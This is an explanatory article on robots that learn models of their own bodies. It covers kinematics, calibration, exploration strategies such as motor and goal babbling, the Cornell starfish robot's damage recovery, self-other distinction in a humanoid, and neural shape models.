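# Robots that learn models of their own bodies, and how the models are checked against the body and after damage

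## What a robot's model of its own body is

A robot self-model is a robot's internal model for predicting its own states or behaviour. In most of the research, the model predicts where parts of the body, such as the hand, elbow or foot, will be once the motors have turned to given angles. A robot needs such predictions to plan its movements. An engineer usually writes the model in advance, but in a smaller line of research the robot learns some or all of it. The robot moves, its sensors and some cameras record what happens, and a learning algorithm fits a model to the record.

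People can check a model of this kind by using a camera or a laser tracker to measure where the arm went. They can also unplug a motor or attach a stick to the end of the arm to see whether the model is still accurate and whether the robot can learn a better one. It is much less obvious what one would measure to check the statements that language models make about themselves.

### Joints, angles and the position of the hand

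A robot arm is a chain of stiff parts, called links, connected by joints. A revolute joint turns like a hinge, and a prismatic joint slides. The end effector is the gripper, tool or bare tip at the far end of the arm. The arm's morphology is its shape and structure, meaning which parts it has, how large they are and how they connect. Its kinematics is the relation between the joint angles and the positions of the parts, without regard to forces.

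A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, usually one for each motorised joint. In the examples from a Cambridge textbook chapter on configuration space, a door has one degree of freedom and a coin lying on a table has three, two for its position and one for its rotation. An arm needs at least six to bring its end effector to any point in space at any orientation, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Planar Kinematics*. A human arm has seven, not counting the fingers, which is why a person can keep a hand flat on a table and still move the elbow.

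Proprioception means a robot's readings of its own state from internal sensors, mainly the encoders that measure how far each joint has turned. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) worked with a humanoid that has 29 degrees of freedom. Their model takes the joint readings as input and returns the region of space the body fills. They compare this to a person picturing where their limbs are with closed eyes. Locating a hand also requires the lengths of the limbs, which have to come from another source because an arm half the size, with its joints at the same angles, gives exactly the same encoder readings.

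A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Take a flat arm that moves over a tabletop, with a first link of 30 cm and a second of 20 cm. Call the shoulder angle a, measured from the x axis, and the elbow angle b, measured from the line of the first link. The tip of the arm is then at

x = 30 cos a + 20 cos(a + b)

y = 30 sin a + 20 sin(a + b)

These are the MIT course's equations for a three-link arm, with the third link removed. When a is 30° and b is 60°, the first link ends at 26.0 cm along x and 15 cm along y. The second link points at 90°, so it adds its full 20 cm to y and nothing to x, and the tip is at (26.0, 35.0) cm.

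Forward kinematics is this calculation from joint angles to position. A self-model that performs it makes a forward prediction, because it gives the place of the tip before any motor has moved. For each pair of angles there is exactly one answer. (Some self-models also predict dynamics, which brings in forces and masses: how fast the arm swings, or whether a walking robot tips over.)

Usually the robot knows where the gripper must go, such as to a cup, and has to find joint angles that put it there. This is called inverse kinematics. The point (26.0, 35.0) has two solutions, the one above and another at roughly a = 77°, b = −60°, where the elbow bends to the opposite side. The second is useful when an obstacle blocks the first. A point 55 cm from the shoulder has no solution, because the arm is only 50 cm long when straight. A point 5 cm away has none either, because the arm cannot fold to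 less than 10 cm. With more than six joints, the number of solutions can be infinite. For many arms nobody can write the answer as a formula, so a computer searches for it numerically. The search uses the model, so any mistake in the model's lengths causes errors in the angles.

### The engineer's description and the learned model

Engineers have supplied robots with models of themselves for more than half a century. *A self-aware robot taught itself how to use its body* (Rao, 2022) gives the example of Shakey, a robot that scientists in California built around the time of the Apollo moon landings and loaded with a model of itself. Today engineers usually start these models from computer-aided design (CAD) drawings and often store them in the Unified Robot Description Format (URDF), which the developers of the Robot Operating System introduced in 2009.

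A URDF file is plain text. *Understanding URDF* (Tola and Corke, 2023) shows part of one for a flat arm with two joints, much like the arm above. The entry for the base link gives its shape, a box half a metre on each side. The entry for the first joint names the links before and after it, gives its axis of rotation, and places it half a metre above the base's origin. Other entries can hold masses and the simplified shapes that software uses to check for collisions. A program can work out the forward kinematics from such a file without any data from the robot's movements.

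Tola and Corke collected 322 URDF files and found 60 robots that more than one source had described. For 11 of the 60, the forward kinematics differed between the sources. Some of these differences may reflect different conventions, such as which point on the wrist counts as the end, but a user who downloads one file in place of another can get a different prediction for the same joint angles. Much of the work of making these files is manual. In Tola and Corke's survey of URDF users, *Understanding URDF: A Survey Based on User Experience* (2023), 67% of 439 respondents had developed a description by hand and 61% had taken one from a CAD tool. Respondents could tick several answers, and some who ticked "by hand" may only have edited an existing file.

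The format cannot describe some bodies. The ROS Wiki's *XML Robot Description Format (URDF)* lists the main exclusions as flexible parts, because links must be rigid, and parallel robots, because the structure must branch like a tree. In a parallel robot, several chains of links meet again at the same moving part.

Even a careful description is of the robot as designed, and the robot as built differs slightly. *Physically Constrained Kinematic Calibration for High-Precision Robotic Needle Guidance* (Gollapudi, Maier and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to manufacturing tolerances, assembly errors, joints that flex slightly under load, and encoders whose zero point is slightly off. Together these typically cause millimetres of error at the tip. On the two-link arm, in the pose computed above, an encoder offset of one degree at the shoulder shifts the tip by almost 8 mm. *A Unified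 Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues, 2026) adds imperfect gears and heat, which lengthens the links, to the list of causes.

The standard remedy is calibration, in which the engineer keeps the structure of the supplied model and uses measurements to correct its numbers. Gollapudi and colleagues measured the tip of a six-joint medical arm with a laser tracker and adjusted 19 numbers: seven lengths, six joint-angle offsets, and six that describe where the robot stands relative to the tracker. The error fell from 1.049 to 0.865 mm on 60 new configurations, and from 3.220 to 0.726 mm on data for which they had deliberately offset the joint angles. Tobuschat and colleagues modelled bending, heat and gear errors as well as geometry, and reduced the mean error of an industrial arm to 26.8 micrometres, compared with 102.3 when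 they corrected only the geometry.

There is no sharp line between a supplied model and a learned one, because calibration also learns from the robot's movements, though within a structure that someone else has specified. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) likewise describes self-modelling as an extension of classical system identification, which estimates a machine's parameters from its measured behaviour. Designers differ in how much they supply at the start. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, tell the algorithm which joint follows which and have it find the axes. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, also withhold the placement and types of the joints and the shapes of the parts.

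The evidence that a learned model is more accurate than a nominal one is mixed. On a real six-joint arm, Chen and Tan's learned model predicted the position of the end effector with a median error of 6.4 mm, against 11.7 mm for a calibrated version of the nominal model, and it was more accurate at 13 of 15 configurations. But when the arm moved to targets without correction on the way, the nominal model did better, with a median error of 4.8 mm against 6.0 mm on the 12 targets that both models could handle. Careful calibration of other arms gets the error below a millimetre. The arms and measuring set-ups differ, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but accuracy looks like a weak reason to learn the model from scratch for a rigid, intact and well-documented arm.

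The better reason for a robot to learn its own model is that bodies change. *Embodied Self-Supervised Learning (EMSSL) with Sampling and Training Coordination* (2023) points out that wear over long use alters an arm's link parameters. A model trained earlier then becomes less accurate. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that a CAD model may not be easy to obtain for a robot after damage, wear or repair. Adding a tool also changes the body. Attaching a 5 cm stick to the end of the two-link arm, in line with the second link, moves the tip in the example pose from (26.0, 35.0) to (26.0, 40.0). The old file then gives a tip position that is wrong by 5 cm in every pose, until a person edits the file or the robot learns a replacement.

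The description also takes labour to write and maintain. The benefit of self-modelling may grow with the complexity of the body. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (2022) compares two ways of using the same kind of data on robots of varying complexity. One trains a controller directly by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The other first trains a self-model, then uses it to train the controller. The advantage of the second method rose with the number of degrees of freedom, which accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the advantage (R² = 0.90). However, *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* describes self-modelling as "sample intensive", meaning that it needs a lot of data, though able to cope with very large changes in the robot.

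### The body, the recording and the fitted model

The body, the data and the model are easy to confuse in this work. The body has real lengths. The data are what encoders and cameras recorded while the body moved. An algorithm fitted the model to those data, without any other measurements of the body.

Suppose a camera records the two-link arm as it moves, but a setup mistake makes every measured distance 10% too long. The algorithm fits link lengths of 33 and 22 cm, which are also 10% too long. The model still matches the recordings perfectly. For the example pose, it predicts (28.6, 38.5), exactly what the camera recorded. New recordings from the same camera would not reveal the error because they contain it too, but checking the links with a tape measure would.

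Internal fit is how well a model reproduces the kind of data it was fitted to, or how well its own predictions meet a goal. External accuracy is how closely its predictions match measurements not used to fit it, such as where the arm arrives. These independent measurements are called the ground truth, though they also contain errors. Chen and Tan note that their figures for the real arm combine the model's error with errors in reading the marker and in aligning the camera's coordinates with the robot's.

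The second half of the definition of internal fit, which concerns goals, matters for control. Suppose the model has the correct length for the first link, 30 cm, but the wrong length for the second, 22 cm. To bring the tip to (26.0, 35.0), inverse kinematics gives joint angles of about 25.7° and 67.0°. In the model, these angles put the tip exactly on the target, but on the real arm they put it at (26.1, 33.0), 2 cm short.

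Chen and Tan found both kinds of mismatch in a simulated seven-joint arm. They built two models that could draw the arm in any pose and differed only in their joint axes. They estimated the first model's axes from images and the second's from measured positions and orientations of the end effector. The pictures were about equally good, 0.55 decibels apart on a standard measure of image similarity, but the predicted positions of the end effector were off by an average of 34.19 mm in the first model and 2.49 mm in the second. They then gave both models the same targets to reach. Although the solver brought each model's predicted tip to within about 0.03 mm of the target, the simulated arm missed by an average of 7.636 mm when it carried out the first model's commands and 2.280 mm when it carried out the second's.

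### What "self" means here

The "self" in "self-model" means only that the model is in the robot whose body it predicts. A copy of the two-link equations on a laptop would be an ordinary model of an arm.

Hod Lipson, a professor of mechanical engineering at Columbia University and a co-author of the 2021 work on full-body models, links a robot's model of itself to self-awareness. He has pursued the idea at least since a starfish-shaped robot of 2006, and Orbiter's *Building Self-Aware Robots* reports his view that simulating oneself is a basic building block of self-awareness. In a 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, which Jonathan Low's blog excerpts, he argued that self-awareness comes in degrees and begins with questions like "Where is my hand going to move?" In this view, a system is self-aware to the degree that it can simulate itself. He also told Quanta Magazine (2019) that he used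 a physical robot because he wanted a closed system with inputs, outputs and a boundary.

When the full-body study appeared in a journal, Columbia Engineering's announcement, *A Robot Learns to Imagine Itself* (2022), quoted Lipson as calling self-modelling "a primitive form of self-awareness" and describing the robot's version as "trivial compared to that of humans". He made a much larger claim to Rao, that the work, done on a tabletop arm with four degrees of freedom, was "a first step towards sentient robotics". *Robot that can perceive its body has self-awareness, claim researchers* (2022), a news article from the same day, reports that the developers think the model makes the robot self-aware and that others disagree. Measuring the model's error in millimetres would not settle that disagreement.

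## Gathering movement data and finding which body is one's own

A robot without a description of its body has to work one out from data it records while moving, and its designers have to choose the movements. A physical robot cannot run faster than real time, as a simulation can, and each trial wears its parts and drains its battery. A poor choice of movements can also make predictions unreliable across whole regions of poses, even if the model fits the recorded data well.

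### Random movement and systematic sweeps

In the simplest method, motor babbling, the robot moves its joints to random angles, records where its hand ends up, and repeats. Rolf, Steil and Gienger (2010) connect this method with "body babbling" in *Goal Babbling Permits Direct Learning of Inverse Kinematics*. The psychologists Meltzoff and Moore proposed body babbling as a stage in infants' first movements, by analogy with the babbling that comes before speech.

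The robot can instead collect poses on a grid, stepping each joint through a fixed set of angles and visiting every combination. On the two-link arm from the first section, steps of 10° give 36 settings per joint and 1,296 poses, which take about 22 minutes at one pose per second. An arm with six such joints has 36⁶ poses, or about 2.2 billion, which would take 69 years at the same rate. Random poses have the same problem, because a given number of them lie further apart with each extra joint. Rolf and Steil argue in *Goal Babbling* that a learner with a human body, a modern humanoid's, or one like an elephant's trunk could not try all the combinations in its lifetime.

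One shortcut is to move a single joint at a time and hold the others still, which on the two-link arm takes 72 poses instead of 1,296. *Embodied Self-Supervised Learning (EMSSL) with Sampling and Training Coordination* points out that the robot may then miss data that only a combined movement of several joints would produce. How much this matters depends on what is built into the model. Sweeping the shoulder with the elbow straight moves the tip round a circle of radius 50 cm, and sweeping the elbow with the shoulder at zero moves it round a circle of radius 20 cm centred on (30, 0). If the model has the two-link equations built in, these circles are enough to work out both link lengths. A neural network without the equations has no example in which both joints are away from zero, so its prediction for a = 30°, b = 60° is a guess.

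### Babbling towards goals

In goal babbling, the robot picks target positions for its hand and tries to reach them using what it has learned so far, badly at first. Rolf, Steil and Gienger developed a version to learn inverse kinematics directly, as a function from the desired hand position to the joint angles.

Random babbling is poor preparation for that task because different joint angles can put the arm's tip in the same position. The two-link arm can reach (26.0, 35.0) with its elbow at either 60° or −60°. A learning algorithm that averages these two solutions arrives at a = 53°, b = 0°, a straight arm that points in the right direction but extends 6.4 cm beyond the target.

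Goal babbling deals with this by recording whole paths. At the start, the learned function returns nearly the same "home posture" for every target. The robot tries to move its hand in a straight line from one target to the next, with small disturbances in the joint angles so that it sometimes finds something new. If two different postures on such a path put the hand in the same spot, then somewhere between them either the hand turned back or the joints moved while the hand stood still. Both events show up in the recording. Rolf and colleagues therefore give each sample a weight between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the hand moves in the intended direction and 0 when it moves in the opposite one. They multiply this weight by the ratio of hand movement to joint movement, then refit the function to the weighted samples. Every batch also includes the home posture, which keeps the function from drifting.

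In their simulations, a flat arm 1 m long learned to bring its tip to a given height with an error of about 2 cm, even with 50 joints. A Honda humanoid learned to move its right hand to target positions within a 20 cm cube in front of its body, with errors of around 1.5 cm. These tests used exact positions from the simulator. When the team added noise to the hand positions of a three-joint arm, the results got worse only when the noise had a standard deviation above 4 cm.

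Rolf and Steil found that the number of movements goal babbling needed to bring the error down to 10% hardly rose between 2 and 50 joints. They also used it on a physical robot, the trunk-shaped Bionic Handling Assistant. In *Goal Babbling with Direction Sampling for simultaneous exploration and learning*, Rayyes and Steil write that the method needs a few hundred movements even for robots with many joints.

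Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, compared four exploration strategies on a simulated arm with 15 joints. They scored each by how close the arm then came to 100 test positions, chosen independently of its exploration. The best strategy picked goals in regions where the arm's success at reaching was changing fastest. Random goals came second and random motor commands third. The worst strategy chose motor commands actively, favouring regions where the prediction error was falling fastest. Baranes and Oudeyer explain that this strategy needs a fair number of samples in each region before it can compare regions, and the space of commands for 15 joints is too large for that.

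They also object that exploring motor commands spends a lot of time on different ways of doing the same thing, such as ten ways to push a ball forward when the robot could have learned to push it in ten directions. But a robot sometimes needs these alternatives. If a joint jams, for instance, it may have to reach everything differently. Liu, Hitzmann and colleagues (2019), in *Local Online Motor Babbling*, note that goal babbling learns as few alternatives as possible. They first used it on a robot arm with artificial muscles and 10 degrees of freedom, then let the arm babble locally around individual goals to find other muscle patterns that reached them. Goal babbling for the hand also gives no direct information about the shape of the rest of the arm, so it is better suited to reaching than to keeping the elbow from hitting things.

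### Choosing the movement on which rival models disagree

A robot can also learn from fewer movements by keeping several candidate models and making the movement for which their predictions differ most. Suppose a camera has seen the two-link arm only with its elbow straight, with the tip always 50 cm from the shoulder. Link lengths of 30 and 20 cm fit these recordings perfectly, but so do 20 and 30, and more recordings with a straight elbow can't distinguish them. With the shoulder at 0° and the elbow at 90°, however, the 30-and-20 arm has its tip at (30, 20) and the 20-and-30 arm at (20, 30), 14 cm away. If the elbow can fold completely, the gap grows to 20 cm. The robot can calculate these gaps before it moves, without knowing which candidate is right, because it only compares their predictions.

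In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson at Cornell University used this principle in a starfish-shaped robot with four legs, eight motorised joints with an angle sensor on each, and two tilt sensors. The angle sensors only confirmed that the motors had reached the commanded positions. The robot learned its shape from the tilt of its main body. When a leg pushes against the floor, the body tips by an amount that depends on the leg's length and attachment point. The program started without the layout of the parts and could consider any flat arrangement of eight limbs, in chains or branching trees.

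A run began with a random movement, during which the robot recorded its tilt. A search program then produced 15 candidate bodies, each a small physics simulation, and kept adjusting them to bring their simulated tilt closer to the recorded tilt. Next, the program searched for a new movement for which the 15 candidates' predictions of tilt differed most. The robot carried out that movement, and the program added the new recording to the earlier ones and went back to adjusting the candidates to match them all.

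After 16 cycles the program kept the most accurate candidate model. It then used that model to search in simulation for a sequence of motor commands that would move the body forward, and the robot tried the sequence on the floor. If the sensors later gave unexpected readings, or a signal came from outside, the robot could make exploratory movements again and correct its model.

*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (Koos, Cully and Mouret, 2013) describes the experiment a little differently, with 16 candidates, 15 movements from a fixed set of 36, and an external camera to measure the body's orientation. The figures above come from Bongard, Zykov and Lipson. The camera is the most important difference, because a robot that depends on one could not repair its model far from a laboratory.

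The Cornell team compared three procedures, with 30 runs of each, to test whether the choice of movements helped. Each run used 16 physical movements and roughly 250,000 simulated trials. The first procedure moved at random and fitted the models at the end. The second also moved at random but refitted the models after every movement. The third, the full procedure, chose movements by disagreement between the models. In the table, "correct topology" means that the final model had the right parts attached to each other.

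| | Random movements, models fitted at the end | Random movements, models refitted each time | Movements chosen by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct topology, intact robot | 7 of 30 runs | 8 of 30 runs | 13 of 30 runs |
| Mean model error, intact robot | 9.62 cm | 9.7 cm | 7.31 cm |
| Mean error in length of damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Refitting after every random movement made almost no difference on the intact robot, so the improvement there came from choosing the movements. The difference in the number of correct models, 13 of 30 runs against 7 of 30, could be luck (a simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.10). The difference in error is stronger evidence, because the averages differ by more than 2 cm while single runs had a standard deviation of only 1.2 to 1.5 cm. Even the best procedure got the topology wrong in 17 of 30 runs.

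Disagreement among the candidate models also served as a rough guide to their error. A robot cannot compute the true error of its model, because it has no correct description of its body for comparison, but it can compute how much its candidates differ. Across the 30 runs with chosen movements, disagreement and true error had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.425 (P < 0.02). This statistic compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Runs with less disagreement tended to end with better models, though there were plenty of exceptions. Fifteen candidates fitted to the same recordings in the same kind of simulation can also share the same error, so the experimenters had to use their knowledge of the real body to check the models' accuracy.

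The team used the correlation to choose a model for walking. They took the run with the closest agreement, which had converged towards the correct body, and searched 30 times for a gait in its best model. They then tried all 30 gaits on the physical robot. The distances did not match the predictions exactly, and the team suspected that the causes were friction and symmetrical postures, where the outcome is hard to predict. But the gaits tended to carry the robot forward, unlike 30 random sequences of movements.

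Then the robot lost the lower part of one leg. Modelling restarted from the best model of the intact body, with another 16 movements per run. The program could now change only the sizes of the limbs, keeping the connections it had inferred earlier. The damaged leg was 9.7 cm long. With movements chosen by disagreement, the estimates were off by 2.17 cm on average, a little over a fifth of the true length. They also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.55 cm, against about 3 cm for both random procedures. Using a corrected model, the robot found a different gait and kept moving forward.

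The recovery is impressive, but the damage was fairly easy to model because the search started from the right topology and a shortened leg changes only a size. At that stage, the search could not have produced a model of a body with a leg that had come loose and jammed against its neighbour.

Koos and colleagues also object that the procedure can use movements to improve a part of the model that is irrelevant to the task, merely because the candidate models disagree about it. They add that it requires a lot of computation and has no safeguard against gaits that work in simulation but fail on the robot.

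Choosing movements worked for the starfish robot, but on the 15-joint arm, actively chosen motor commands did worse than random ones. The starfish's candidate models were complete bodies in a simulator, so a single tilt reading could count against many of them at once. The strategy used on the arm had no such structure to start from and had to sample the space of commands. Baranes and Oudeyer also warn that a robot that always explores where it is most uncertain can get stuck on things it will never learn to predict, because its sensors miss the relevant variable or its model is of the wrong kind. A small robot alone on a laboratory floor probably encounters few such things.

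### Which of the bodies is the robot's own

The starfish robot's tilt readings came from its own body, but a camera image may also show a person or a second robot. If a robot learns its shape from the wrong figure, it ends up with a model of that figure's body instead of its own.

Chen and colleagues studied this problem with a 29-joint humanoid, the Unitree G1. A fixed camera about 2 m in front of the robot recorded 25,667 frames with a person also present. The team made another 9,000 frames in simulation, with two identical humanoids. For each frame, they cut out two silhouettes with an existing segmentation program. They also had the joint readings from the same moment, but no label marked either silhouette as the robot's.

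The training signal comes from timing. One of the silhouettes in the current frame must match the current joint readings, while silhouettes from other moments probably do not, since the robot was in a different pose. Learning to pull matching pairs together and push mismatched ones apart is called contrastive learning.

In this case, one neural network turns the joint angles and the direction the robot is facing into a list of 16 numbers. Another network does the same for each silhouette, after a step that standardizes its size and position in the picture. Both networks scale their lists, treated as vectors, to length one. The similarity, s, between the joint-angle list and a silhouette's list is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Within a frame, each silhouette receives a weight proportional to exp(s / 0.003), and the weighted sum of the two silhouette lists represents the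 whole frame. Dividing by such a small number magnifies small differences in similarity, so similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 give weights of about 97% and 3%.

Training then compares 32 frames at a time. If uᵢ is the list for the joint readings of frame i and vⱼ the blended list for frame j, the loss for frame i is

−log [ exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / 0.01) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / 0.01) ]

where the sum runs over all 32 frames. The loss is small when the joint readings resemble their own frame much more than the other 31. Giving the weight to the person does not achieve this, because the person's outline changes independently of the robot's joints and gives no clue to which frame the readings belong to. Giving it to the robot does. The network thus comes to pick the right silhouette although nobody ever corrects its picks.

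On held-out frames, the network chose the robot's silhouette 99.69% of the time next to a person and 99.50% of the time next to an identical simulated robot. It could not have told the two robots apart by appearance, as it might have done with the robot and the person. Chen and colleagues also found that after training, the joint readings were much more similar to the robot's silhouette from the same moment than to its silhouettes from other moments.

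The researchers compared their network with four general vision-language models, which accept pictures and text, and with a version of the network that averaged the two silhouettes' similarity scores with equal weight. They gave the vision-language models the scene and the joint angles. Random guessing would score 50%.

| | Robot and person, real | Two robots, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 99.69% | 99.50% |
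| Trained network with equal weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |

Chen and colleagues describe the general models as performing at or only marginally above chance, which is fair for most of these scores but not for LLaVA's 77.02%. LLaVA may have been distinguishing the robot from the person by appearance, since it fell to chance when the two bodies were identical. The comparison is also uneven, because the network was trained on thousands of frames and the general models on none. It shows that these models do not match joint angles to outlines without training on the task, but it does not test whether they could learn to.

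There are also reasons for caution about the 99% figures. The network is sensitive to its settings: in the scene with a person, accuracy fell to 75.38% with lists of 8 numbers, to 93.40% with lists of 32, and to 68.84% when the divisor in the weights was 0.3. The team's main result, 99.69%, is the same as the score of the best combination in that comparison, so it may slightly overstate the network's accuracy. Every frame also contained exactly two candidates, one of which was always the robot, so the network never had to detect that the robot was absent. A second robot that copied every movement exactly would presumably defeat the method, because both outlines would fit the joint readings equally well.

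The chosen silhouettes are the training data for the humanoid's three-dimensional body model. To test how much wrong choices matter, Chen and colleagues randomly replaced some of the robot's silhouettes with the other figure's and retrained the model. They measured overlap, the area that the predicted and true silhouettes share divided by the total area they cover together. Overlap was 0.902 both when all the silhouettes were correct and when the network had chosen them. It fell to 0.867 when 90% were correct, 0.770 at 80%, 0.716 at 70%, 0.522 at 60% and 0.107 at 50%.

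The loss is mild at first and then steep. At 90% the main shape survives, but a faint trace of the other figure appears around it, which would be a nuisance for a robot that used the model to avoid collisions. At 50% the labels carry no information about which figure is the robot, so there is little to learn from them. The experiment tested only random errors. A network that made consistent errors, say whenever the robot's arms hung at its sides, might do more damage to those poses than the same number of random errors.

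### What the data cost

The starfish's 16 movements and the humanoid's 25,667 frames are not directly comparable. The starfish had only eight joints, its simulator already contained the physics, and the resulting model was little more than a stick figure. Each run also required a quarter of a million simulated trials. The figure of 16 movements covers only one run, which on the intact robot usually produced the wrong topology. The team chose the model it used for walking from 30 runs, which took 480 movements in total.

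The humanoid had 29 joints, and its model had to learn the shape of the whole body without any information about how the joints connect. A camera running at 30 frames per second can record 25,667 frames in only about 14 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a varied set would take longer to collect.

Robots that learn to walk by trial and error on the physical machine, without a self-model, need to move more than robots that have one. Koos and colleagues cite a four-legged robot with a broken leg that needed about 670 tests over two hours, and a damaged snake-like robot that needed about 600 tests over ten hours. In *Accelerating Self-Modeling in Cooperative Robot Teams* (Bongard, 2009), several four-legged robots with similar bodies shared their self-models, which sped up the modelling.

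## Choosing a form for the model and fitting it

Once a robot has recorded its movements, its designers choose what kind of model to fit to the recordings. For the two-link arm, they could use the equations from the first section and solve for the two unknown lengths, which takes only a few measured positions of the tip. They could also train a neural network, with thousands of adjustable weights, to predict the tip's position from the two angles. Either model can fit the recordings well.

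The equations are an explicit self-model, because a person can read their parameters as lengths, joint axes or connections between parts. No single weight in the network corresponds to a length or an axis, so the network is an implicit self-model. The choice affects how much data the robot needs, what a person can check afterwards, and which bodies the model can represent.

### A simulated skeleton

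The starfish robot's candidate models were explicit. Each took motor commands and output the movement of the whole body, and the fitting signal was the mismatch between simulated and recorded tilt. The simulator supplied the physics and limited the body to eight limbs in a flat arrangement, so the search could not have found a ninth limb or a flexible one, however much data it had.

The Cornell team wrote that neural networks could replace the simulated bodies and would be more biologically plausible, but gave two reasons for avoiding them. One was that it would be difficult to assess whether a network was correct, whereas a person can check a simulated skeleton by looking at it. The count of correct topologies in the previous section required comparing each final model with the real robot part by part, which a list of network weights does not allow.

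The team considered their other reason more important. The robot built its model from tilt-sensor readings alone, and a network trained on those would predict only tilt. To plan a walk, the robot also needs to predict how far forward a movement will carry it. A simulated skeleton fitted to the same readings can predict that distance, because the simulator computes the whole movement.

### A network for the position of the tip

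In 2019 Robert Kwiatkowski and Hod Lipson used a neural network to model an arm with four degrees of freedom. According to Columbia's announcement, *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (Evarts, 2019), the arm moved at random and recorded about 1,000 trajectories of 100 points each. The network started with no information about physics, geometry or the motors. After less than 35 hours of training, it matched the physical arm to within about 4 cm.

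A network of this kind takes joint angles or commands and returns the position of the end effector. The usual training signal is the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded position, summed over the recordings:

loss = Σ ‖predicted position − recorded position‖²

Training repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce this sum. The method assumes very little about the body, but someone has to choose the end effector beforehand as the part to predict and supply measurements of it.

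Evarts writes that the robot at first had no idea whether it was a spider, a snake or an arm. Even after training, a network that returns only the position of the tip does not contain the body's shape. The two-link arm can reach (26.0, 35.0) with its elbow at (26.0, 15.0) or at (6.8, 29.2). The network would return the same tip position for both poses, although a cup at (26, 15) blocks only the first. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen and colleagues object that models of the end effector alone are of little use in a crowded workspace where the whole arm has to avoid collisions.

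### Which points in space the body fills

Their alternative takes a point in space and the joint angles, and returns the signed distance from that point to the nearest part of the robot's surface. The distance is positive if the point would be outside the body, negative if it would be inside, and zero if it would be on the surface.

In the example pose, the second link of the two-link arm runs straight up from (26.0, 15.0) to (26.0, 35.0). If the links are 4 cm thick, the point (30, 25) is 4 cm from the link's centre line and 2 cm outside its surface, so the signed distance there is +2. At (28, 25) it is 0, and at (26, 25) it is −2. If the elbow then straightens while the shoulder stays at 30°, the link swings away and the signed distance at (30, 25) rises to about +4.7. A program that tests enough points can reconstruct the whole arm's shape in any pose.

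The network has three parts. One processes the point X, another processes the joint angles A, and the last combines their outputs into the signed distance:

H(X, A) = F(C(X), K(A))

The coordinate network C has one layer, and the kinematic network K and the combining network F have four each. The weights take up only 1.1 MB.

Chen and colleagues trained their model on points from the arm's surface, without measuring signed distances. They placed five depth cameras around a real four-joint arm, four at the sides and one above. A depth camera records how far away each pixel is, so a program could merge the five views into a cloud of points on the arm's surface and estimate which way the surface faces at each point. The arm moved to random poses until the team had 7,888 pairs of joint angles and point clouds. At about 8 seconds per pose, this took roughly 17 hours. They used 90% of the pairs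 for training, which took about a day on one graphics processor.

Training uses three properties that any signed distance must have. In the formula, ∇H is the direction and rate of the fastest increase in H as the point moves, n is the direction the surface faces, and α is a constant.

loss = ∫ | ‖∇H‖ − 1 | over all of the space

 + ∫ ( |H| + 1 − ∇H · n ) over the surface points

 + ∫ exp(−α|H|) over the points off the surface

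The top line is small when the value rises by 1 cm for each centimetre that the point moves directly away from the body. The middle line is small when the value is zero at the measured surface points and increases outwards, so the network learns which side is inside. The bottom line penalises values near zero anywhere else. Without it, the network could produce an extra surface in empty space, where no measured points constrain it.

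Chen and colleagues also tested whether learning the whole shape helps to locate the end effector. In simulation, they froze the trained kinematic network K and trained two additional layers on top of it to predict the end effector's position. The error was about 0.5 cm, compared with 1.3 cm for a network of the same architecture trained from scratch on the same task. The comparison somewhat favours the reused network, because a point cloud contains much more information about each pose than a single position does. Still, it shows that what K had learned about the body's shape was useful for predicting a quantity it had not been trained on.

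The model requires calibrated cameras for training and accurate joint angles throughout. It does not represent which part of the body fills a point, so it cannot distinguish the gripper from the elbow without extra training to identify parts. It also cannot represent shape changes that leave the joint angles the same, such as a link sagging under a heavy load. The merged images from five cameras were noisy, and Chen and colleagues say such data may not be good enough for very fine detail.

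### Learning the shape from silhouettes

In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used a single colour camera instead of five calibrated depth cameras. The camera stood 1 m from a four-joint arm about 44 cm tall. The team painted the arm black and blue and put it in front of a plain background so that a simple colour filter could reduce each picture to a silhouette of 100 by 100 pixels. They used 10,000 silhouettes for training and validation.

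A silhouette shows an outline but not depth, so the network cannot learn from measured surface points. It has to produce a silhouette of its own for comparison. Each pixel corresponds to a ray, a straight line from the camera through that pixel into the scene. The program takes 64 points along the ray, and for each one the network returns a density and a visibility. Density is near 1 where the body fills the point and 0 where the space is empty. Visibility is near 1 if the camera has a clear view of the point and 0 if something blocks it. The brightness of the pixel is the sum of their products:

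pixel = Σ density × visibility, over the 64 points on the ray

A ray that passes through air, enters a link, and comes out on the other side might have densities of 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 at five points along it. Only the air in front and the first point of the link are visible, so the visibilities are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Multiplying each density by its visibility and adding the products gives 1, so the pixel is white. A ray that misses the arm has a density of 0 everywhere, so its pixel is black. The training signal, or image loss, is the average squared difference between these computed pixels and the pixels of the recorded silhouette. Every step is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the loss.

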